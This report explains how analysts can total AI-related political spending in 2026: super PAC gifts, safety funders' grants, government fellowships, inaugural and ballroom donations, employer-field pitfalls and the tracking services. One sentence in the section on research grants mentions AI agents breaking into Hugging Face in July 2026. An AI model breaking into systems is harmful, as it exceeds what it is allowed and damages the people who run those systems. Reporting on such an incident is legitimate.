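The first three rows add up to about $3.1 million in known candidate spending by the light-regulation side, using the tracker's figure of $1.9 million for Texas and Illinois. The total could rise to $6.1 million if American Mission Florida spent all of its $3 million on races. Public First's ad should be kept separate because the figure for its cost comes from an announcement and the ad may not count as election spending.

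Headlines can also make federal money look like state money. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) reported that AI-focused committees had raised $107 million and spent $55.5 million. Both figures came from a tracker of federal races, so neither belongs in a state total.

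## Influence spending that appears in neither election nor lobbying reports

Foundations and companies can pay for policy research, train congressional staff and host conferences on AI without reporting the cost to the FEC or under the LDA. Much of this spending still leaves a public record, but analysts have to look in a different place for each kind. Many totals also leave out inaugural donations because they don't count as campaign contributions, although the FEC receives reports of them.

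| Kind of spending | Safety-aligned example | Industry or light-regulation example | Best record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and advocacy grants | Survival and Flourishing Fund | OpenAI's policy research grants | Funders' grant lists, company announcements, tax returns |
| Fellowships in government | Horizon Institute for Public Service | Company-backed science fellowships | Tax returns, lists of fellows and sponsors |
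| Issue advertising | Public First Action | Build American AI | Google and Meta advertising archives |
| Paid online creators | Videos funded through Manifund | Influencers recruited for Build American AI | Public project pages, news reports |
| Events | FAR.AI's outreach program | R Street Institute's course for congressional staff | Grant descriptions, organizers' websites |
| Gifts to official projects | No known example | White House ballroom | White House donor list, company statements |
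| Inaugural donations | No known example | Meta, Amazon, Nvidia and Sam Altman | FEC Form 13 |

The records are uneven even within one row. Manifund, an online funding platform, publishes its projects, including a documentary about California's AI debate and a group that runs campaigns aimed at AI companies. Build American AI's payments to influencers may not appear in any archive, so a search will find Manifund's small video grants first, whichever side pays creators more.

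### Safety funders' grants

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder of work on AI risk. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organization committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (training and recruiting people) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026.

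That last figure is easy to confuse with Coefficient's total funding across all causes, which include global health and farm animal welfare. Coefficient directed more than $1 billion in total in 2025 (Berger, 2026, *2025 Letter from the CEO*), and the total for 2026 is about $2 billion (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*).

Commitments can also cover several years. Coefficient's $68 million commitment to Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, runs for three years, so assigning all of it to 2026 would overstate that year's spending. Much of the money also funds work that has little to do with politics. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, supports a new organization for research on alignment, or how to make AI systems do what people intend.

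Coefficient doesn't give a separate total for policy work in that announcement. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving set up a team for US AI policy, so the policy grants may not even be part of the $1 billion. Individual records give some idea of their size:

- **Policy research.** Coefficient recommended $11.5 million over two years for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, according to Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*.
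- **Events and outreach.** It recommended $6.65 million over two years for a FAR.AI program that connects people in AI safety research and governance (Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI*).
- **Policy abroad.** Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists $461,069 for Training for Good, partly for a fellowship in European technology policy. A total for American politics should leave this out.

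An analyst could add up policy spending by reading every grant description, but the total would still be a minimum. The *AI safety funder bulletin* adds up the public grants in two of Coefficient's funds to estimate that it gave $400 million for AI safety in 2025, and notes that the amount of nonpublic grants is unknown. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, is harder to track because it sends the reports on its private funds only to donors, according to *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*. Longview directed over $60 million in 2025, and its AI team supported US policy advocacy.

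The Future of Life Institute needs a different check because it both campaigns for AI safeguards and funds other groups. Its grant announcements and tax returns are the first sources to consult. The total spending reported on the returns already includes the grants, so adding the announced grants to that total would count them twice.

Adding foundation grants to lobbying totals can also count the same money twice. When a foundation funds Encode and Encode spends part of the grant on lobbying, that part appears in both the foundation's list of grants and Encode's LDA report.

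### Fellowships that place staff in government

The Horizon Institute for Public Service pays people with technical knowledge to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks for one or two years. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles tax returns, shows $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 2022 through 2024. The largest, $11.8 million, came from Good Ventures, the foundation that provides most of Coefficient's money, so listing that gift under both names would double-count it. Another $14 million came from the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which both manage giving accounts for donors the returns don't identify.

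Salaries give a rough estimate of the cost of the placements themselves. A job posting by the Horizon Institute for Public Service lists a range of $78,000 to more than $190,000 a year, so ten fellows would cost about $0.8 million to more than $1.9 million a year, before training and overhead.

Companies have funded similar programs. The American Association for the Advancement of Science says Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia gave substantial support to its first group of congressional AI fellows. Wood (2025) describes a later group of six fellows, chosen from more than 230 candidates, with terms from September 2025 through August 2026. The companies' support for the first group doesn't establish who paid for the later one.

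Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight argued in the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* that fellows shouldn't work on policies in which their funders have an interest. He was criticizing Horizon, whose fellowships he described as the AI industry placing its staff in Congress. Horizon replied that its program doesn't exist to pursue particular policies. Stretton's objection applies equally to company-funded fellows, so a spending total that includes either kind of fellowship should include both.

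Broader programs need more careful classification. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists 15 fellows in Congress in 2026, but they also work on cybersecurity, privacy and energy. R Street Institute's *Congressional Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* is a six-week course for people who already work on congressional staffs. It presents AI policy "through a market-oriented lens" but doesn't pay anyone's government salary, so it belongs with events. Stanford University's three-day boot camp for congressional staff in August 2026 also belongs with events, but it fits neither the industry side nor the safety-aligned side.

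### Corporate grants and mixed funds

The industry grants with published amounts are much smaller than Coefficient's. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* announced $1 million for outside policy research and up to $1 million in credits for its models. The credits should go in a separate column, because they probably cost OpenAI less than their list price and recipients may not use them all.

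Some funds combine money from both sides. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a research fund of more than $10 million supported by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with philanthropies and Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder and major AI safety donor. Unless the donors publish how much each gave, the fund needs its own line in the tally. Humanity AI, a coalition of foundations, doesn't fit either side well. Its new grants, which total more than $18 million, include support for journalism and $3 million to give communities a voice in how AI is used, according to the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*.

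The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, could soon change the comparison. The bulletin projects that the foundation will give $250 million for AI safety in 2026, after giving nothing in 2025. It bases this on $130 million in grants announced so far and the foundation's plan to give $1 billion across all causes.

### Inaugural donations

A presidential inaugural committee may accept unlimited donations, including from corporations, but not from foreign nationals. It must report its donors on Form 13 within 90 days of the ceremony, according to the FEC. A political committee that donates to an inauguration also reports the gift on its own filing, under "other disbursements" (FEC), and lobbyists and their employers also report their gifts on Form LD-203. Form 13 is the best base for a total, and the other filings can be used to check it.

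President Trump's 2025 inaugural committee first reported $239 million, a record. Its amended filing of July 31, 2025 shows $246.8 million accepted and $6.2 million refunded, which leaves $240.6 million. News accounts of the original filing name these AI-related donors:

| Donor | Reported amount |
|---|---|
| Meta | $1 million |
| Amazon | $1 million |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive | $1 million |
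| Nvidia | $1 million |
| Microsoft | Six figures |
| Perplexity and C3.ai | Donated, exact amounts not given |

The first four add up to $4 million, less than 2 percent of the committee's net donations. Altman's gift was personal, according to KION, so a search for OpenAI as a donor could miss it. NBC News' *Major corporate interests and megadonors gave $239 million to fund Trump's inauguration* lists Nvidia among the six-figure donors, but KION and Business Standard both report that it gave $1 million. The entry on Form 13 would show which amount is correct.

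A total for the 2025–26 election cycle can also miss these gifts because of their dates. The inauguration was on January 20, 2025, and a gift made in December 2024 falls just before the cycle began. Campaign Legal Center dates the start of the AI industry's heavy political spending to late 2024 and counts the inaugural gifts as part of it. But its total of more than $180 million covers only super PACs and dark money groups, so the inaugural gifts would be on top of that figure.

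### Gifts to the White House ballroom

The public knows most of the ballroom's donors but almost none of the amounts. In October 2025 the White House released a list that included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Palantir, without saying how much each would give (PBS's *Who's paying for Trump's $300 million ballroom?*). Eight months later, Fortune (2026) found that almost no donor had disclosed a figure, even though members of Congress had written to ask.

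The ballroom donor list is also incomplete. Nvidia isn't on it, although its chief executive has spoken publicly about the company's donation, according to the San Antonio Observer's *These Are The 37 Donors Helping Pay For Trump’s $300M Dollar Ballroom*. A White House official said that some companies didn't want to be named until disclosure rules required it.

One amount is public because it came out of a lawsuit. Al Jazeera's *Who are the private donors funding Trump's White House ballroom?* (2025) reports that YouTube, which belongs to Google's parent company, agreed to pay $22 million toward the ballroom to settle Trump's suit over the 2021 suspension of his account. An analyst could list that payment but should label it a settlement, since it also ended the lawsuit.

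Dividing the $300 million cost by the 37 donors is not a useful way to estimate any company's contribution. The average is about $8 million, but YouTube alone is paying nearly three times as much, and Trump has said he will contribute his own money.

Company letters to Congress are the best source for how the gifts came about. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) published replies in which Microsoft said a fundraiser had approached it and Amazon said it had begun discussing possible amounts in August 2025. Amazon arranged its gift with the Trust for the National Mall, a nonprofit. The trust's tax return may eventually show how much the trust received, but probably not who gave it.

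Warren's office points out that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia all had antitrust matters before the administration. That is a good reason to treat the gifts as influence spending, rather than as spending on AI policy specifically, because a company might have given mainly to help with a merger or an investigation.

### One foundation's grants under narrow and broad definitions

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organizes grants for Tallinn and other donors, publishes enough detail to show how much definitions matter. In its 2025 round, twelve evaluators rated applications and Tallinn made the final decisions. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* itemizes most of the recommended grants and gives a total of $34.33 million.

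A narrow definition counts only groups that campaign on legislation. Four recipients fit it fairly clearly: the AI Policy Institute ($1,635,000), the Center for AI Safety Action Fund ($772,000), Encode ($516,000) and the Secure AI Project ($383,000). The last three helped sponsor California's SB 1047 or SB 53.

A broad definition counts all AI safety work, including technical research. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sorted the 89 recipients based on their websites. It put AI work at about $29.4 million, or between $28.2 million and $30.6 million depending on how groups that work in more than one field are counted.

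There are reasonable stopping points between the two:

| What counts | Recipients added at this step | Running total | Share of the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advocacy on legislation | The four groups above | $3.3 million | 10% |
| Plus policy research | RAND's technology policy center, Foundation for American Innovation, Centre for the Governance of AI, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, The Future Society | $6.8 million | 20% |
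| Plus groups that mix research with public persuasion | AI Futures Project, Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Palisade Research | $11.5 million | 34% |
| All AI work | Everything else on AI, including technical research | $29.4 million | 86% |

The total grows almost ninefold without any change in the grants. The middle rows depend most on judgment, and another analyst could easily add or remove a few groups. Nearly all the grants are for general support, so the list doesn't show how much of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's $1.6 million paid for research and how much for persuading the public.

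The broad total is also less certain to reach the recipients, because about $9.7 million of the round consists of matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if a group raises money elsewhere. If no group did, the broad total could fall to about $20 million. None of the four advocacy grants depends on matching. The narrow total could rise slightly, to $3.4 million, if it counts the $520,000 advance grant that the Secure AI Project had already received, which was more than the final recommendation.

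None of the four advocacy groups appears in the 2026 round on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's website, but that round includes about $1.5 million for PauseAI Global, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems. Counting only a fixed list of groups would therefore give the false result that the fund's advocacy spending fell to zero. It would also be risky to conclude that Tallinn stopped supporting the four groups, since he can make grants outside this process.

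### Whether research grants are political spending

The case for counting research grants as influence spending is that policy depends on expertise and funders know this. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that philanthropy can build technical expertise before governments are ready to regulate, and that regulators could later hire the people it supports. Policy research can have a more direct effect. The Washington Examiner reported that RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, said at an internal meeting in 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action." A foundation that funds such work may influence a rule more than a donor who pays for a television advertisement.

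Funders also say some of their grants have a policy purpose. Coefficient's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance sought projects in policy, law and international coordination, and typically offered $200,000 to $2 million a year. In its announcement, OpenAI presented its research grants as a way to develop ideas that governments could adapt.

The case against counting grants as political spending is strongest for technical research. When AI agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, a Coefficient grantee, to help analyze the break-in. That work was useful to OpenAI whether or not Congress ever passed an AI law. Most scientific research could eventually affect policy, so a definition that included any possible effect would classify much ordinary philanthropy as political spending.

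Researchers may reach conclusions their funder dislikes, whereas a campaign group usually takes money to promote a position it already holds. This difference matters less when the funder chooses groups whose views it knows. General support grants also make it hard to tell how much freedom a grantee has.

The disagreement is over whether to classify money by what it pays for or by what it might eventually change. The first method works better because grant descriptions can often show what the money pays for, while no record measures a study's later effect on a law. On that basis, advocacy grants belong in a total for political spending, policy research belongs on a separate line, and technical research belongs in neither.

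Analysts who prefer the broad definition have to apply it to companies too, which means adding the OpenAI Foundation's expected $250 million and the AI labs' own spending on safety research, most of which has no published total. These amounts are often missing from claims that safety funders outspend the industry.

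## Deciding whose money counts as AI money

Anthropic develops AI models and is also the best-known corporate funder of the safety-aligned side, so its political spending belongs in a total for the AI industry but not in a total for supporters of light regulation. An analyst therefore needs to record both what business each company is in and which policies its political money supports.

### Sorting companies by side

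The table below assigns a company to a side only if its own money has gone to a group on that side.

| Company | Business | Evidence | Side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI developer | $40 million to Public First Action | Safety-aligned |
| Meta | AI developer | Its own state committees | Light-regulation |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Investor | $50 million to Leading the Future | Light-regulation |
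| OpenAI | AI developer | No super PAC gifts; positions have changed | Unassigned |
| xAI, owned by SpaceX | AI developer | Supported SB 1047; its founder gives to Republican groups | Unassigned |
| Google | AI developer | Opposed SB 1047; lobbies on many other subjects | Unassigned |

OpenAI is the hardest to place. It opposed SB 1047 in 2024, but *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it has since asked for testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluations before a model's release. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) states that the company has not given to any super PAC, candidate or campaign and has no employee-funded PAC. Its president and his wife helped fund Leading the Future with their own money. Any label for OpenAI should include a date, and "unassigned"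 is safer than a label based on its president's donations.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in how Congress regulates AI. Citation Needed notes that critics accuse the company of pushing policies that would benefit its business, and both Anthropic and OpenAI are preparing to sell shares to the public. A study of corporate influence should therefore include Anthropic's gifts, even though a study of support for light regulation should leave them out.

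### What joined lists can answer

Adding Anthropic's political spending to that of OpenAI's president shows how much AI companies and their leaders put into politics, but the two must be counted separately to show how much money supports each policy. Sledge reported that the two networks spent a combined $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, then distinguished them by their donors and aims.

The separation matters most in the race for New York's 12th district, which accounts for about 42 percent of that sum. Citation Needed's tracker shows $13.2 million from the Public First network supporting Alex Bores and $8.2 million from Leading the Future's network opposing him. The combined $21.4 million correctly measures what AI groups spent on the race, but it is more than two and a half times what the industry spent against Bores.

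Campaign Legal Center keeps the sides together in its total of more than $180 million. That suits its argument that a few companies and wealthy people are drowning out the public. It doesn't give the split, but one combination of known gifts fits the total closely:

- $75 million to Leading the Future from the Brockmans and Andreessen Horowitz
- $65 million from Meta to its state committees
- $40 million from Anthropic to Public First Action

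If Campaign Legal Center reached its total by adding these gifts, about $140 million came from donors who favor light regulation and $40 million from a safety-aligned donor, before Meta took back $25 million. The match could be a coincidence, because the group also names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a donor, and none of these gifts came from him.

Some lists also combine AI and cryptocurrency spending. White (2026) reports in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that super PACs from the two industries spent $250 million, including $170 million from crypto groups. Only about a third of the total is therefore AI money.

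### How the employer field works and fails

Personal donations are harder to sort than corporate ones, and the main tool is the employer field in FEC filings. Citation Needed's tracker shows these entries for the Public First super PACs:

| Donor | Employer | Date in 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, chief executive | Anthropic | May 4 | $1,000,000 |
| Peter Lofgren | Anthropic | June 8 | $999,900 |
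| Jan Leike | Anthropic | June 8 | $400,000 |
| Nicholas Joseph | Anthropic | June 10 | $250,000 |
| Shauna Kravec | Anthropic | June 11 | $500,000 |
| Adam Jermyn | Anthropic | June 22 | $5,000 |
| Name not shown | University of California | Not shown | $500,000 |
| Name not shown | Google DeepMind | Not shown | $250,000 |

The six Anthropic donors gave $3,154,900. Four of the gifts, worth about $2.15 million, arrived within four days. The timing suggests colleagues were responding to the same appeal, but doesn't show that the company organized it.

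A search for AI companies would miss the $500,000 from the University of California employee. The university is almost certainly not the source of the money. The donor could be an academic with no financial stake in AI, or someone who has invested in an AI company or married a founder of one. An analyst would need the donor's name from Schedule A to find out more. The entry is probably in a report for an earlier quarter, because the Anthropic and Google DeepMind gifts account for nearly all of the $3.4 million that the Public First super PAC raised from April through June.

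The employer field also records only the job a donor held at the time of the gift. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) mentions that Amodei gave $5,000 to the Biden Victory Group in 2020, when he was a vice president at OpenAI. A search of that year's records by employer would list the gift under OpenAI rather than Anthropic, the rival company he later led.

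Reporters sometimes describe an employee's donation as the company's. The Washington Examiner wrote that the Public First super PAC received $5,000 "from Anthropic rival OpenAI," which seems to contradict OpenAI's statement that it doesn't give to super PACs. Axios attributed donations in the same filing to employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The Examiner most likely mistook the donor's employer for the donor.

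Donations by couples cause a similar problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman donates $25 million to Trump's MAGA Inc* credits Brockman with the whole donation to the super PAC, but Gizmodo, citing FEC records, reports that he and his wife, Anna, each gave $12.5 million.

Analysts also can't tell which side a donor supports from the employer's name. In July 2026, according to Stan, a group of OpenAI employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for Guardrails Alliance, which opposes the super PAC that OpenAI's president had funded. Counting all OpenAI staff as donors who favor light regulation would put that money on the wrong side.

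### Three ways to count a personal gift

Many people who work in AI also give to parties, candidates and causes that have little to do with it. Three tests, from strict to loose, determine how much of that money to count:

1. The recipient exists to affect AI policy. Gifts to Leading the Future, Public First and Guardrails Alliance pass, whatever the donor's motive.
2. The donor has publicly given an AI-related reason for the gift. This test adds gifts to parties, candidates and general political groups.
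3. The donor has a financial or professional interest in AI. This test adds all of the donor's other political gifts.

Money that passes a stricter test also passes the looser ones. The resulting totals can be called the AI-group total, the stated-reason total and the interest total.

All three have weaknesses. The AI-group total leaves out gifts made directly to candidates or to super PACs supporting them, even when AI is the obvious motive. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Public First gave $3 million to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047. If an Anthropic employee gave to that super PAC directly, the total would miss the gift.

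The stated-reason total depends on donors being open about their motives, so it leaves out gifts from donors who had the same motives as those counted but didn't state them.

The interest total includes money from the silent donors, but also a great deal of ordinary party giving. Shultz (2026), in *Anthropic's Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand*, describes Anthropic's Tom Brown as a new donor to Republican causes. The interest total would include his gifts, and an analyst who sorted them by employer could wrongly label them safety-aligned.

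### Greg and Anna Brockman

The Brockmans gave $25 million to AI groups, all of it to Leading the Future. They canceled their second $25 million gift, so it doesn't count under any test.

Their $25 million to MAGA Inc. fails the first test because the group exists to support Trump. It probably passes the second. According to Gizmodo's summary of an interview Brockman gave to Wired in February 2026, he described his political giving as a way to encourage government support for AI. He said this after donating, and he may have had other reasons he preferred not to mention, such as access to the administration. But the second test requires only that he gave an AI reason, so his stated-reason total is $50 million. The interest total is at least that much, and could be higher if the couple also made smaller gifts.

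Brockman's later statements make it harder to tell what he wanted from Leading the Future. Rozen (2026) reported on October 21, in *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation*, that Brockman had signed Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement for OpenAI. The signers agreed to work with independent auditors and to keep their AI tools from hacking other systems. In a 2025 post, Brockman wrote that "being pro-AI does not mean being anti-regulation." According to Stan, he said in a May 2026 interview that he disagreed with some of the super PAC's spending decisions.

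Critics think such statements are insincere. Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance told Rozen that some industry leaders "pay lip service to regulation" because they know what the public wants. But Brockman's positions may be consistent, since a donor could sincerely support outside audits and still want Congress to override stricter state laws. The agreement Brockman signed is voluntary, and Leading the Future says it wants a national framework for AI while opposing rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development."

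How the recipient used the money matters more for measurement than whether Brockman was sincere. Leading the Future received the $25 million and spent heavily on candidates who favor light regulation, so the gift counts as support for that position. If Brockman later funds a group that wants binding safeguards, that gift should count as support for safeguards, and the earlier gift should keep its classification.

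### Whether Brockman's gift was also OpenAI's

OpenAI describes the Brockmans' gift as personal. In its June 2026 statement, the company said it does not direct Leading the Future or "have visibility into their operations," and that no outside political group represents its views.

Three pieces of evidence complicate that account. Transformer reports that OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, advised on setting up Leading the Future and its affiliates. He was also thought to have picked one of the super PAC's two leaders. When asked about the pick, neither OpenAI nor the super PAC denied it. Nathan Leamer of Build American AI, who had named OpenAI as a funder, told Transformer that "the corporate funders all have a say." OpenAI responded that Lehane was consulted in 2025 but is no longer involved.

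The groups' policy positions also moved together. OpenAI dropped its support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability and endorsed a stronger bill, SB 315. Build American AI endorsed SB 315 soon afterward, siding with OpenAI over another group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, Leading the Future's largest donor, which opposed the bill. OpenAI may have influenced that choice. But SB 315 had already passed when Build American AI endorsed it, and the group may simply have wanted to stop fighting a popular law.

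The Tech Oversight Project accuses OpenAI of lying about its role in creating the super PAC. The evidence supports the claim that a senior OpenAI executive helped set it up, but doesn't show that OpenAI paid for it. FEC filings list the Brockmans as the donors. Leamer's messages are the only known evidence to the contrary, and he may have been using the company's name as shorthand for its president.

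The gift affected OpenAI even if the company had no part in it. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, attributes Brockman's reversal to pressure from staff. According to Stan, Brockman told employees he felt terrible that the super PAC "keeps reflecting on the company." That helps explain why journalists link the money to OpenAI, but the link doesn't make it a corporate donation. The most accurate entry is $25 million from "OpenAI's president and his wife" and $0 from OpenAI.

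### Marc Andreessen and Benjamin Horowitz

Andreessen, Horowitz and their firm have an AI-group total of $50 million, the sum they gave Leading the Future.

The pair also fund crypto committees. Fairshake exists to influence crypto policy, so gifts to it fail the first test, even though Leading the Future copied its strategy. Counting Fairshake as an AI group because it shares a donor with one would greatly inflate the total. By White's count, Fairshake's network spent $154.5 million on the midterms, about four times as much as Leading the Future's.

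The second test is hard to apply because the two men usually give several reasons at once. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) call bad government policy the greatest threat to technology startups, a complaint that goes well beyond AI. When they explained their support for Trump that July, they criticized the Biden administration's policies on AI, cryptocurrency and antitrust, according to Techdirt. Techdirt's Mike Masnick argues that they were really upset because President Biden and some of his officials wouldn't meet with them.

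AI was clearly one of their stated reasons for supporting Trump, so any gifts they made to pro-Trump groups on those grounds pass the second test. There is no sound way to assign a percentage of such a gift to AI, so an analyst should count it in full and label it "mixed motives." The analyst should exclude gifts to crypto committees unless the donors cited AI as a reason for them.

The total counted by stated reason is therefore at least $50 million. The total counted by interest is higher because it includes the crypto gifts, but calculating it requires searching FEC records under the firm's name and both founders' names.

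White's *Tech Influence Watch* lists $139.9 million for Andreessen Horowitz under money that has gone to Trump and his family, but that figure can't be used as a measure of the firm's political spending. The same list includes $2.3 billion for the United Arab Emirates, which as a foreign government can't legally donate to American campaigns. The list must therefore cover business deals as well as political gifts, so the $139.9 million may include business deals too.

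### Elon Musk

Musk shows how much the choice of test can matter. Colvin (2026), in *Elon Musk quietly becomes biggest known donor in midterm contests*, reports that he gave more than $276 million between July and October 12:

| Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Senate Leadership Fund | Electing Republican senators | $158 million |
| America PAC | Musk's own super PAC, mainly turning out voters | $76 million |
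| Lone Star Liberty PAC | Supporting Ken Paxton for Senate in Texas | $10 million |
| Others | Not itemized | About $32 million |

Elon Musk gave the Senate Leadership Fund $75 million on September 9 and $83 million on September 23, according to The News International's *Elon Musk's $158 million GOP donations revealed in new federal election filings* (2026).

Political Wire's *Elon Musk Pours Another $76 Million to Boost GOP* (2026), quoting Politico, reports that Musk gave more than $442 million over the whole election cycle. EconoTimes' *Musk’s $446 Million Midterm Contributions Put Super PAC Power in Focus* (2026) puts his total at nearly $446 million by the end of October. Colvin and Politico both report a figure of $76 million, but Colvin's covers gifts to America PAC since July, while Politico's covers gifts to all Republican groups in the first two weeks of October. Adding Politico's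 $76 million to Colvin's $276 million could count some October gifts twice.

None of the recipients Colvin names exists to affect AI policy, so Musk's known AI-group total is $0. Colvin says the money is meant to save Republican majorities in Congress. Unless Musk has said he made a particular gift because of AI, his stated-reason total is also $0. But he has a large interest in AI through SpaceX, which owns xAI, so his interest total is nearly $446 million.

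It isn't clear which side Musk's gifts would belong on. Many Republicans want a federal law that overrides state AI rules, but Musk and xAI both supported SB 1047, the vetoed California bill that would have imposed binding safeguards. If an analyst uses the interest total, the gifts need a separate "unassigned" row.

### What holds under all three tests

| Donor | AI-group total | Stated-reason total | Interest total |
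|---|---|---|---|
| Greg and Anna Brockman | $25 million | $50 million | At least $50 million |
| Andreessen and Horowitz, with their firm | $50 million | At least $50 million | More than $50 million |
| Elon Musk | $0 known | $0 known | Nearly $446 million |
| Together | $75 million | At least $100 million | About $546 million or more |

The choice among these rules is arguably arbitrary, and it can raise the total more than sevenfold with no change in what anyone gave. That is a good reason not to publish a single figure as "AI money." An analyst can still draw conclusions by checking which ones depend on the rule.

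The largest donor depends on which money counts as AI money. Andreessen and Horowitz lead in gifts to AI groups, while Musk gave more than four-fifths of the total from donors with an interest in AI.

The partisan balance also depends on whose money is counted. In late November, Citation Needed counted about $25.9 million in combined spending by the two AI networks to support Democrats and $25.3 million to support Republicans, a nearly even split. Adding the Brockmans' gift to MAGA Inc. tilts the total toward Republicans, and adding Musk's makes it overwhelmingly Republican.

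Other conclusions hold under every test, including that AI wealth funds both sides of the policy fight. The strictest test already counts gifts from Anthropic staff on one side and from Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans on the other, and looser tests can only add to these totals.

A few people also supply most of the money. Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans gave about 99 percent of the outside contributions to Leading the Future's network through June 2026. Five Anthropic employees gave more than 90 percent of what the Public First super PAC raised from April through June. One man accounts for more of the interest total than everyone else in the table.

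The largest named donors on the light-regulation side gave far more than those on the safety-aligned side. The Brockmans gave $25 million to Leading the Future, about six times the roughly $4 million that named employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the University of California gave to the Public First super PACs. The looser tests add another $25 million from the Brockmans. The gap would close only if Anthropic's staff had made very large gifts elsewhere or if Musk's party donations counted as support for AI safeguards. This comparison leaves out anonymous donors, including those who gave to Public First Action, and they may have given much more than Anthropic's staff.

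## How trackers and newsrooms build their totals

Most published totals for AI election money draw on the same FEC filings, yet in 2026 they ranged from about $12 million to more than $400 million. Most of the differences come from which committees and donors each publisher includes and whether it counts gifts or spending. A few come from errors. Tech Influence Watch, for example, appears to leave out $12.75 million that a nonprofit gave to one of its own super PACs.

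### The two main AI trackers

Molly White, who writes the newsletter Citation Needed, runs Tech Influence Watch. Transformer, a publication about the politics of AI, runs the AI Campaign Finance Tracker.

| | Tech Influence Watch | AI Campaign Finance Tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Main records | FEC filings | FEC filings |
| Industries | Cryptocurrency and AI | AI |
| Donors | Tracked companies, their executives, senior staff and major investors | Donors to tracked committees, and staff of AI companies |
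| Updates | As new filings appear | Every six hours |
| Transfers | Mostly removed from network totals | Left in each committee's total and also listed separately |
| State races | No | No |

Tech Influence Watch measures money given to crypto and AI committees. It also measures money given by people and companies with large interests in those industries, including their ordinary gifts to parties and candidates. White writes in Citation Needed's *Frequently asked questions* that choosing which employees to include involves judgment calls. Searching FEC data for a list of employers therefore won't reproduce the site's total. In *Colophon*, White also mentions correcting misspelled names and duplicate entries by hand.

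Transformer's *About This Tracker* describes a more automated process. Its software downloads new filings, replaces old versions with amended ones and traces gifts that reach a committee through an intermediary. Staff choose which committees to track. Transformer introduced the tracker in *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* and promised there that journalists would verify all additions.

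Neither publisher is neutral about AI politics. White accepts no industry funding and argues that both AI camps present self-serving lobbying as principled advocacy. Transformer's funders have included Open Philanthropy, which also funds AI safety groups, but Transformer has criticized the safety-aligned side for hiding its donors. Readers can check the dollar figures against FEC filings, so these views matter more for which committees the publishers include and how they label them. For example, Transformer calls the two sides "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety," while Citation Needed describes Public First as a network that "claims to be pushing for" stronger regulation.

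### Watchdogs, newsrooms and advocacy groups

PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* applies one method to every group that spent independently on House and Senate races, which makes it useful for comparing AI committees with other interest groups. It covers 681 groups in the general election, using FEC filings through November 13, 2026, and calculates how much of each group's money backed winners. Because it measures spending, it can't show who provided the money.

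OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, sorts donations into industries by the donor's employer and occupation. It includes donations from individuals because corporations can't give to candidates from their own treasuries. This method can show where an industry's workforce donates, but it also counts donations made for reasons unrelated to the industry.

Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs* (2026) counts corporate contributions. It found that crypto, AI, Big Tech and online betting companies supplied $294 million, 57 percent of the $517 million corporations had reported spending. A count of corporate money should exclude Greg and Anna Brockman's personal gifts to Leading the Future. Public Citizen campaigns against corporate political spending.

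The Intercept's analysis combines FEC records with independent ratings of how competitive each race was. Sledge used the ratings to show that only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending went to contested general election races. Changing the rating of one expensive race from "safe" to "contested" could change that percentage considerably.

The New York Times has reported information that filings didn't show at the time, such as Brockman's decision to cancel his second gift. Such reporting can correct an announced total months before a tax return or FEC filing does, but readers often can't check it because it may depend on private messages or unnamed sources.

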